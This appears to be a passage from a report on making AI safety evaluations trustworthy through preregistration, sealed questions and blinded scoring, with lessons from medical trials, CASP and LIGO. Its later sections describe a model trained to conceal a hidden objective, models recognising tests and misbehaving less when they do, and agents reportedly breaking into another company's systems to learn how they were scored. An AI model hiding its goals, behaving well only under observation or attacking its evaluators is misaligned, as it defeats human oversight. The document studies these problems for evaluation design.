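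Most of a plan does not need to be secret. In the example, the developer could publish the claim, the sample size, the threshold, the publication date and how it will treat crashes without helping anyone cheat or cause harm. The custodian might need to seal only the description of the test population and the parts of the scoring rule that quote harmful requests. It could release those when it retires the questions.

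## Does registering in advance change what gets reported?

Medical researchers have had to register their trials for about twenty years, long enough for others to check whether registration changes what they report. A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group that includes the leading journals, made registration a condition of publication. Laws in the United States and other countries now also require researchers to register their trials and name the outcomes in advance.

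### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published in 2000 or later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

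Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had not declared a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented that benefit as the main result, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. Some of these benefits may well be real, since a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks. But an investigator who has registered heart attacks as the primary outcome can't easily present lower blood pressure as a success.

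Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. Investigators used placebos about as often after 2000 as before, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Journals' preference for positive results is also an unlikely explanation, because researchers nearly always publish trials this expensive. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes at about the same time, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

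The outcomes had also changed. In their list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something indirect, such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Improving such a measure is usually easier than preventing deaths. But the share of trials finding a benefit also fell among those that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, from seven of 14 to one of 21.

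Registration before publication is also a loose standard. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their investigators cannot have registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before starting work. They must have registered during or after the trial, when they may already have known something about the results.

Other comparisons give conflicting results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable primary results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The unregistered group is small, and teams that ignore registration may be careless in other ways. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the test drug as often as unregistered ones. This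 may be because companies registered trials early when they expected them to succeed. Overall, registration probably reduces the number of false successes in medicine, but these studies can't show by how much.

### COMPare and the missing outcomes

Researchers can register one plan and report another. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a registry entry if there was none, then searched the published paper for every planned outcome. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trialists disclosed the change.

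Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The trialists correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new.

Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies examined the effect on statistical significance and found that the discrepancies favoured significant results in half of the trials.

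The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Trials with discrepancies | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
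| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *British Medical Journal* formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter and left it to the trialists to reply. Editors at the *Journal of the American Medical Association* suggested that errors in a registry were the responsibility of the people who ran it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration, a task that had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

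The two journals that rejected every letter also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but their papers reported several unplanned ones.

Trialists sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, as editors at the *Annals* objected, but the team had accepted every change that the trialists declared. A fairer objection is that the headline figure treats all discrepancies alike, although leaving out one of a dozen secondary outcomes may do little harm. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome entirely.

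Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study at the end and disclosed this in the paper. They had asked the trialists only to disclose such changes.

### Registered Reports

Psychology had a similar problem with unreliable results. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe a project that repeated 100 published studies. Only 36% of the repeats produced a significant result in the same direction as the original, and the effects were about half as large.

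One response was the Registered Report, a type of article whose question and method reviewers judge before the data exist. If they approve the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the paper whatever the result.

An invented example shows what this adds to ordinary preregistration. Suppose that researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 40 are true. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, they will get 32 true positives and three false ones, so 35 of the 100 results will be positive. If journals publish all of those but only one in ten of the 65 negative results, the share of positive results in print will be

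35 / (35 + 6.5) ≈ 84%.

The share would be 84% even if every researcher had preregistered and followed the plan exactly, because journals would still choose papers by their results. With Registered Reports, it would be 35%. In practice, researchers may also choose Registered Reports for their riskier ideas, so publication bias may not explain all of any difference between the two kinds of paper.

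A custodian that promises to publish every score does for AI tests what the journal does for a Registered Report.

### Slow uptake in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that such initiatives received few submissions compared with the main conferences, and that AI publication venues still did not require preregistration in 2025.

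Jake Hofman and four colleagues designed a short preregistration template for predictive modelling, in which researchers train a program to predict an outcome from data. Jessica Hullman, one of the four, explains why the field needs it in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*. Suppose researchers want to predict how often people will share a social media post. If they ask whether a post will get at least ten shares, their model can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. If they try to predict the number of shares, the same data explain only about 35% of the variation. Researchers who choose the question after seeing both results can make the problem look nearly solved or mostly unsolved.

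The template has two parts because modellers often can't choose a method until they have worked with the data. Before training, they record the question, the data, the metrics and the simpler models they will use for comparison. After training, but before they open the test data, they record the final method.

Hofman's team watched six doctoral students use the template to predict teenage depression from survey answers. The team had to remind several of them to specify their metrics. It later asked what they would have done if the test score had been disappointing, and three described steps that could have made the score misleading, such as adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data. The students had just heard an explanation of preregistration, so a form alone won't prevent the problem. Hullman concludes that preregistration is "still an honor system".

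The practice is still uncommon. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. But some researchers have started to register tests of language models, and their papers show what registration can do in this field.

*IatroBench* (2026) tested whether models give a doctor more information than a layperson about the same medical case. It registered eight hypotheses before the main data collection. The paper lists its departures from the plan, including a general system prompt that the registration had not mentioned and the use of scores from a pilot.

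*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a stricter method. Before collecting the main data, the researchers put their predictions, pass marks, prompts and scoring scripts into one file. Whenever the project changes, software recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the recorded value. If the researchers find a mistake in the plan after running the experiments, they leave the original file unchanged. The hash check makes later changes to the file easy to detect, but it doesn't show how many prompts the researchers tried before locking it.

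### A registered study of scaffolds

Gringras, a physician at Harvard University, studied whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, a harness that may make it answer in several steps. He tested six models on four public sets of questions covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored answers.

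An ordinary significance test can show that a scaffold changes the score, but a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the scaffold has no effect. Gringras therefore registered that he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct questioning only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lay within an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points.

Two scaffolds met this standard. One gave the model a few simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with confidence intervals from −1.19 to −0.30 and from −1.37 to −0.28. Both drops were statistically significant but too small to matter under the registered rule. Both scaffolds would have failed with a margin of one point, so a researcher who set the margin after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion.

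The third scaffold split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, partly because the split often removed the options from multiple-choice questions. When Gringras put the options back in a smaller experiment, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss.

The averages hide large differences between models. The scaffold with a critic lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 points each and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. A developer making a claim about one model should register an equivalence margin for that model, because its score could fall even if the average over all six does not.

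Registration did not prevent a basic mistake in the choice of questions. Gringras first registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they were about facts, such as whether a model uses a particular technical mechanism. When he noticed this, he registered an addendum with 500 new questions and kept the old ones as a test of factual recall. He had already begun to collect data, so the addendum offers less protection than the original plan. But readers can see what he changed and why, whereas he could have replaced an unregistered set without anyone knowing.

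The choice of scorer had an even larger effect. Gringras had registered a language model to judge whether an answer was a refusal, but an earlier version of his paper instead used a simple program that looked for certain words. He later returned to the registered judge and compared the two on five exploratory findings. The program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of them. For example, one measure for DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 14.2 points when scored by the program but rose by 3.6 when scored by the registered judge.

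Gringras used the wrong scorer at first despite the plan, but the plan settled which scorer should count. Without it, he could have defended either one after seeing the results. But the four findings were exploratory, so this comparison doesn't show that the main results depended on the scorer as much.

The registration also made failed predictions visible. Gringras made four predictions about particular sets of questions, and only one came true. He had expected scaffolds to have no effect on truthfulness, but the question-splitting scaffold reduced the share of truthful answers from 83.5% to 64.2%.

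A table in his paper lists nine points on which the study differed from the plan at some point, four of which he had corrected by the final version. The other five include adding a sixth model, changing the main statistical method and mistakenly limiting some answers to half the registered length. In a second registered experiment, he reused questions instead of using new ones as planned, and he did not run the planned tests, so he presents those results as descriptive only.

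There are two other reasons for caution. Gringras is the only author, so no co-author shared responsibility for checking his decisions. He also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, so it might suit that model's way of answering even though all the models used the same code. When he left Opus out of the analysis, the question-splitting scaffold still lowered scores by 5.6 points, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. He has published the code and asks an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model.

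### Registration in a biology trial

A test that involves people is harder to repeat than a test of a model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could have both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers preregistered the trial and had independent judges assess the results. They also registered a statistical analysis plan before they learned which participants had had help from a model.

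A plan registered at that stage is written after the first participant has started, so the analysts may already have seen how many people succeeded overall. But as long as they can't tell the two groups apart, they can't choose the analysis that makes the model look most or least helpful. A late plan can therefore be credible if nobody breaks the blinding.

This option is less useful for a developer that tests its own model, because it can usually recognise its new version's answers and can rerun the comparison in private. The developer would need someone else to hold the labels until it had registered its analysis.

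### Who compares the report with the plan?

The trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had registered outcomes, and the journals were listed as endorsing a published reporting standard. An outside team still had to find the discrepancies, and the journals did not publish most of its letters. Editors had a reason to resist the letters, since each one pointed out something they had missed in a paper they had approved.

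An AI custodian that changed the analysis halfway through a test could have the same conflict of interest, and would be a poor judge of whether the change mattered. Someone who neither ran the test nor gains from its result should compare the report with the plan. This need not take long. At one to seven hours each, a single reader could have checked all 67 medical trials in 67 to 469 hours. A safety test should be quicker to check if the plan includes the scoring scripts, because the reader can run them on the stored answers.

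The checker also needs some power. Carro and colleagues suggest that their protocol could in some cases set the requirements for an evaluation contract. Such a contract could specify what happens after each kind of mismatch:

- If the report leaves out the primary outcome or the planned analysis, the custodian publishes the missing result.
- If the developer changes the model during the test, the result applies only to the version that the custodian actually tested, and the developer has to register a new test for the other one.

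A custodian can enforce the first rule more easily than a medical journal can, because the custodian has the model's answers. A journal usually depends on the trialists to supply a missing result.

Outsiders also need to know when a whole test has gone missing. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication of negative results. This would bring something like Registered Reports to AI safety research. The post then gives several reasons for doubt:

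- A failed experiment tells readers little if they don't trust the people who ran it, so the registry would need reviewers, and good reviewers may have better uses for their time.
- Researchers would not register private work, and a public plan could draw attention to dangerous ideas.
- Researchers may not want to spend time writing up failures for a journal that their colleagues do not respect.

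The post concludes that the full registry is probably a bad idea and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

These objections are strong against a registry of all safety research but weaker against one that covers only the tests a developer cites as grounds for releasing a model. The narrower registry would have far fewer entries, and a regulator or large customer could refuse to consider unregistered tests. Giving each test a numbered public entry while keeping its plan sealed would also avoid most of the danger of revealing harmful methods.

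### When a test takes an hour

Medical registration relies partly on trials being hard to hide. The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Patients, doctors and funders knew about them, and the results took years to collect. An AI developer, however, can run many safety tests in an hour on its own computers without anyone outside the company finding out.

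An evaluator could repeat a test until chance produced a success, and only then register a plan. An auditor who compared that plan with the report would find no discrepancy. COMPare's method would not detect this, because it depends on knowing that the plan came before the data.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking by researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher works out the whole procedure on existing models, then registers it with a rule for which future models will qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts. Because that model is not yet available at registration, nobody outside the company that makes it can have tuned the procedure to it.

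They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to decide which peer reviews were AI-generated, but all the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it used people's food diaries to judge on which of two consecutive days they had eaten fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

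The team tried eleven combinations of prompts and settings to find ones that produced a false effect. It counted an effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Across 20 models, about 73% of the combinations that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. In the preregistered part of the experiment, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to do so on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model to appear.

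The 53% threshold probably makes the protocol look somewhat better than it is. The team used 100 pairs of diaries, and a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Some of the false effects may therefore have been chance results that would often disappear in any new test. Thomas and colleagues report that the protocol also protected against false effects at other thresholds. But roughly a quarter of the false effects carried over to the next model, so waiting for a new model reduces the problem without removing it.

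An outside evaluator could adapt this idea to safety by registering a test now and running it on every qualifying model that companies release over the next year. But a developer can't use the method to support a claim about its own model, because it can test that model privately for months before release.

For such a claim, the questions must be what is new. A custodian that keeps them sealed until it has accepted the plan should record when it accepts the plan and when it first uses the questions. An auditor can then check whether the plan predates the first run without relying on the developer's records.

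## Who has to be kept blind, and to what?

A custodian that seals its questions keeps the developer blind to them. Four other parties can bias a safety test: the people who write the questions, those who score the answers, those who analyse the scores, and the model.

| Party | What it should not know | What it might otherwise do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The questions | Train the model on them or on close copies | It can still guess what kind of test to expect |
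| Test writers | The training data and the model's known weaknesses | Write questions that suit or trap this model | Somebody has to know what the training covered |
| Scorers | Which model gave the answer | Give one model the benefit of the doubt | Style or quality can give the model away |
| Analysts | Which label stands for which model | Choose exclusions and statistics that favour one side | The results can give the labels away |
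| Model | That it is in a test | Behave better than usual | It reads every question |

A test of transfer has to avoid the situations that the training covered, so its writers need some information about the training data. To limit what they learn, the custodian can have one person read the developer's description of the data and list kinds of situation that it leaves out. The writers see only that list. They also shouldn't see reports of the model's earlier failures, because aiming at known weaknesses would exaggerate the failure rate and avoiding them would understate it. Red teams are an exception, since their job is to find failures by any route.

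### Two meanings of "double-blind"

In medicine, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the people treating them know who is getting the new treatment. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, and they treat the blinding of outcome assessors, who judge whether a patient has improved, separately. Other medical researchers use the term more loosely. Trask and colleagues used it for their enclave test to mean mutual secrecy, which does not by itself keep the scorers blind.

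A report should therefore name each party that was blind and explain how they were kept blind. Medical researchers often omit the explanation. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind, but five did not explain how they kept them blind.

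Evaluators also have to arrange blinding before the test. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no statistical technique can reliably remove the bias caused by a lack of blinding.

### Assessors who know which patients were treated

The best evidence on blinded scoring comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

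They compared odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', which exaggerated the treatment effect by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

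The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed this bias toward the treatment.

A safety test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that two versions of a model each answer 200 prompts and each give 40 unsafe answers, so the safety training has achieved nothing. A scorer who hopes that the training worked wrongly passes 12 of the trained version's unsafe answers. The scorer has judged 97% of the 400 answers correctly, but the odds ratio is now

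(28 / 172) / (40 / 160) ≈ 0.65.

A high rate of agreement between scorers therefore doesn't show that the comparison is fair, since the few disagreements may all favour one side.

Later reviews suggest a smaller effect. Pitre and colleagues combined within-trial comparisons from 83 trials and found an average exaggeration of 14%, which they rate as moderately certain evidence. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) found no average difference between trials with blinded assessors and trials without them. But that study compared different trials, and *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points out that these can differ in much besides blinding. The within-trial comparisons avoid this problem because they involve the same patients and treatment. They support blinding wherever scoring needs judgment, though the 36% is probably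 too high as a general estimate.

### Language models that judge their own answers

Evaluators often use a language model as the scorer, or "judge", because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. The model may favour answers it wrote itself, even though it has no career or product to protect.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

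bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from its own author).

Because all the judges ranked the same answers, a model would not appear biased just because it wrote better ones. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them. All eight showed the bias, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment measures disagreement with other models rather than with medical experts.

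Hiding the names did not prevent this bias. When the researchers repeated 200 of the questions with the names visible, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or reasoning that resembled their own.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. With no labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices, the strictness of each judge, and two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the prompt described it as their own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true.

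The two studies disagree about labels, perhaps because they used different kinds. Ansari's team showed the names of models, and a model may not recognise its own name, while Chae's team told each judge that a selection was its own. A custodian should remove both kinds of label but cannot expect this to make a judge neutral.

Some judge models favour their own answers even when the marking criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

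Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced the judge's own answer with a wrong answer from another model and found that judges often preferred the wrong answer too. It estimates that the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference that four earlier studies measured. However, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with six unrelated judges, and still found a preference for related models in most cases. The size of the bias is uncertain, but a custodian can easily avoid most of the risk by choosing judges from outside the developer's model family.

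This precaution matters less for a comparison between two versions of one model, because a related judge may favour both. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of unsafe answers from unrelated models and 15% from its own family. If the true failure rates are 20% without safety training and 10% with it, the measured rates will be 18% and 9% with an unrelated judge and 17% and 8.5% with a related one, so the comparison hardly changes. But a rival's model with a true rate of 20% would score 18% with the related judge, one percentage point higher than the developer's equally unsafe model. If the judge is one of the two versions being compared, it may favour that version over the other.

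### A procedure for blinded scoring

Gringras used single-blind scoring in his registered study of scaffolds. He gave the answers random identifiers, checked the files with hashes, and removed traces of the scaffold and any text that identified the model. For about 81% of the answers, blinding was unnecessary because a program compared the model's choice with an answer key. A language-model judge scored the rest.

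For a comparison between a trained and an untrained version, a custodian could proceed as follows:

1. Run both versions on the same tasks with the same harness, and store the original answers.
2. Give every answer a random identifier. A person who takes no part in the scoring keeps the key, which links identifiers to versions, and publishes its hash.
3. Remove model names, company names and technical logs by a rule fixed in advance. The rule must not remove anything that affects whether the answer is safe.
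4. Shuffle the answers from both versions together. If each version had its own batch, a scorer who became stricter during the week would treat them differently.
5. Score every answer by the registered rule, and settle disagreements and exclusions.
6. Ask human scorers to guess which version wrote each answer.
7. Lock the scores and publish their hash. The analysts then run the registered analysis with the versions labelled only A and B.
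8. Open the key and publish the result.

The guesses in step 6 show whether the blinding worked. With 398 answers split equally between two versions, a scorer who guessed at random would usually be right between 45% and 55% of the time. A higher figure may just mean the training worked and the scorer attributed the safe answers to the trained version. The custodian should therefore also check the guesses for only the answers the scorer marked as safe. If the scorer can still tell the versions apart, they are relying on something other than safety, such as a stock phrase in the trained version's refusals.

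The custodian often can't remove such a phrase without changing the answer. Differences in length also remain after stripping. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, even after they allowed for which model had written it. If safety training makes a model wordier, a blind judge may reward it for that. The custodian can report the average length of each version's answers and have people rescore a sample of answers of similar length.

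Analysts can also guess which version is A once they see its failure rate, so the exclusions in step 5 have to be decided before they see it.

### CASP

Protein scientists have run blind tests since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which researchers have long tried to predict from the order of the amino acids. Every two years, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have recently worked out, or soon will, but have not published. The organisers give competing groups the amino-acid sequences. Automatic programs have three days to respond and human teams about three weeks, and each can submit up to five predictions per protein.

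Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. They see group numbers instead of names. The best-known score, GDT_TS, comes from laying the predicted structure over the real one and measuring how many amino acids are close to their correct positions:

GDT_TS = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) / 4,

where *P*<sub>*d*</sub> is the percentage within *d* ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the four percentages are 50, 70, 85 and 95, the score is 75.

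In 2020 "group 427" achieved a median score of about 92. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, told *Nature* that he had guessed it was AlphaFold, the system built by the AI company DeepMind, because its predictions were so accurate. Even with group numbers in place of names, assessors could guess the identity of a competitor that was far better than the rest, but a fixed measure such as GDT_TS left them little room to favour it. Lupas had also supplied a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to determine for about ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. AlphaFold's prediction helped the laboratory solve the structure.

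CASP gives every group the protein sequences but hides the shapes that the groups have to predict, and it uses new proteins each round. A safety test can't share its questions in this way, because a developer that knows a dangerous request can simply train its model to refuse it. A custodian can still copy CASP's independent assessors, its group numbers and its practice of agreeing on the measure in advance.

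### LIGO's false signal

LIGO is a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space produced by events such as collisions between black holes. On 16 September 2010, before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave, a few authorised people secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the effect of such a collision. LIGO's scientists, and their colleagues at the Virgo observatory in Italy, knew that somebody might plant a signal during the observing run, but not whether or when it would happen.

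Software detected the signal within minutes, and the scientists asked astronomers to point telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. The scientists spent about six months checking the signal. They estimated that random noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 the organisers revealed at a meeting that the signal was false.

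This blind injection tested the whole process, including whether the scientists would believe the result. An earlier exercise in 2007 was less successful because the scientists noticed a planted signal but did not think it was strong enough to claim a detection. An ordinary test, in which everyone knows which signals are artificial, could not have revealed that hesitation.

A custodian can plant answers in the same way. People write some clearly unsafe answers, which the custodian mixes with the model's and later removes from the totals. If the scorers catch all of 60 planted answers, then by the rule of three they probably miss fewer than about 5% of answers like those. The planted answers have to resemble the model's in style, or the scorers will recognise them and judge them more carefully than usual.

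### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users would not want it. Reward models are programs that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained it to exploit some of these preferences and to conceal its objective. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. The unwanted behaviour therefore transferred to situations outside that training, as developers hope safe behaviour will.

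Four teams of auditors had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, studying the model's internal calculations and provoking behaviour that gave clues to it. The fourth team, which could use the model only through an API, did not find the objective. One team's failure is weak evidence about API access, but it is consistent with the other reasons for giving evaluators more than an API.

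The auditors knew they were looking for something worrying, which made their task easier than a real audit. A stricter game would give some teams an ordinary model, much as LIGO's scientists had to consider that a signal might be real or planted. The organisers could then count false alarms as well as successes.

### Can a model be kept from knowing that it is in a test?

A safety test should hide from the model the fact that it is being tested, but need not hide which version the model is. This is almost the reverse of a double-blind trial, in which patients know they are in a trial but not which treatment they are getting.

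Sealing the questions does not prevent a model from recognizing a test, because the model has to read them. A question that no developer has seen can still look like a test. The companies in it may have invented names, the files may be suspiciously tidy, and an opportunity to misbehave may appear too conveniently. The harness can also reveal the test, for example if an email account contains only the three messages that the scenario requires.

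Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Much more capable models have appeared since, so today's best would probably score higher than 0.83.

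A model can recognise a test without being asked whether it is in one. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. That figure excludes cases in which the model recognised a test but did not say so. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

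Models' awareness of being tested has already complicated one claim that safety training carries over to new situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that safety training reduced covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across tests unlike its training. They also found that the models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when the researchers removed those mentions. They concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

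The bias is worst when safety training also makes a model better at recognising tests. Suppose that, both before and after training, a model misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the test tasks before training and 60% after, its measured rate of misbehaviour will fall from 16% to 8%. The training will seem to have halved misbehaviour, although the rate in real use is unchanged. Custody, preregistration and blinded scoring would not correct this error.

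Models under test may also try to find out how the test works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had broken into an outside company's systems in July, apparently to learn how they were being scored. A custodian therefore has to protect its scoring rule and answer key from the model as well as the developer.

Evaluators can reduce evaluation awareness by building tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its study of beneficial traits. After the main test, they can ask both versions how likely each task was to be a test, and publish the two rates beside the safety scores. With access to the weights, they can suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did, and see whether its behaviour changes. None of these methods guarantees that a model believes a task is real. If one version recognises far more of the tasks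 as tests than the other does, the custodian should report that the safety result is inconclusive about behaviour in real use.

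## What does a sealed test set cost, and how long does it last?

A custodian has to keep paying for a sealed test set after the first questions are written. Questions leak, models improve and new products bring new dangers, so the custodian needs new questions for as long as anyone relies on the scores.

### What the custodian pays for

Custodians rarely publish what a question costs. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons considered more than 25 candidates to supply AILuminate's prompts, invited six to make full proposals and hired three. Cost was one of its five criteria, but the paper gives no prices. MLCommons also paid two companies to label answers for training its automatic judges, with three people labelling each answer. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, for a total of at most 750 checks on a collection of 24,000 English prompts plus versions in three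 other languages.

Computing costs are easier to find. ARC Prize spends at most $10,000 on a run and publishes the score from a single run, not an average. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved mathematics problems with a budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 per system. Epoch AI also allows 72 hours to work on each problem.

A safety test made of long tasks could be just as expensive, though one made of short chat prompts costs far less. At $300 each, 300 long tasks would cost up to $90,000 a run, and testing a transfer claim takes two runs, one with the safety training and one without.

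The illustrative budget below is for a custodian that replaces 100 of its 300 questions every quarter, or 400 a year. Only the $10,000 per run is a published figure.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | 400 at $500 each | $200,000 |
| Review | Five reviewers per question at $50 each | $100,000 |
| Computing | 20 runs at ARC Prize's cap | $200,000 |
| Staff | Three people at $150,000 each | $450,000 |
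| Legal agreements and secure storage | Lump sum | $50,000 |
| Total | | $1,000,000 |

Before the first test, the custodian would also have to spend $150,000 on the original 300 questions, and more on a reserve. Trask and colleagues cite an estimate that an enclave would add less than 5% to the computing bill. It would probably add more to the legal bill.

Each run costs $50,000 in this example. With 40 runs a year, each would cost $30,000, because the other expenses stay the same. But every extra run exposes the questions again. ARC Prize gives cost, staff time and exposure as its reasons for not testing every submitted model.

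### How a test set ages

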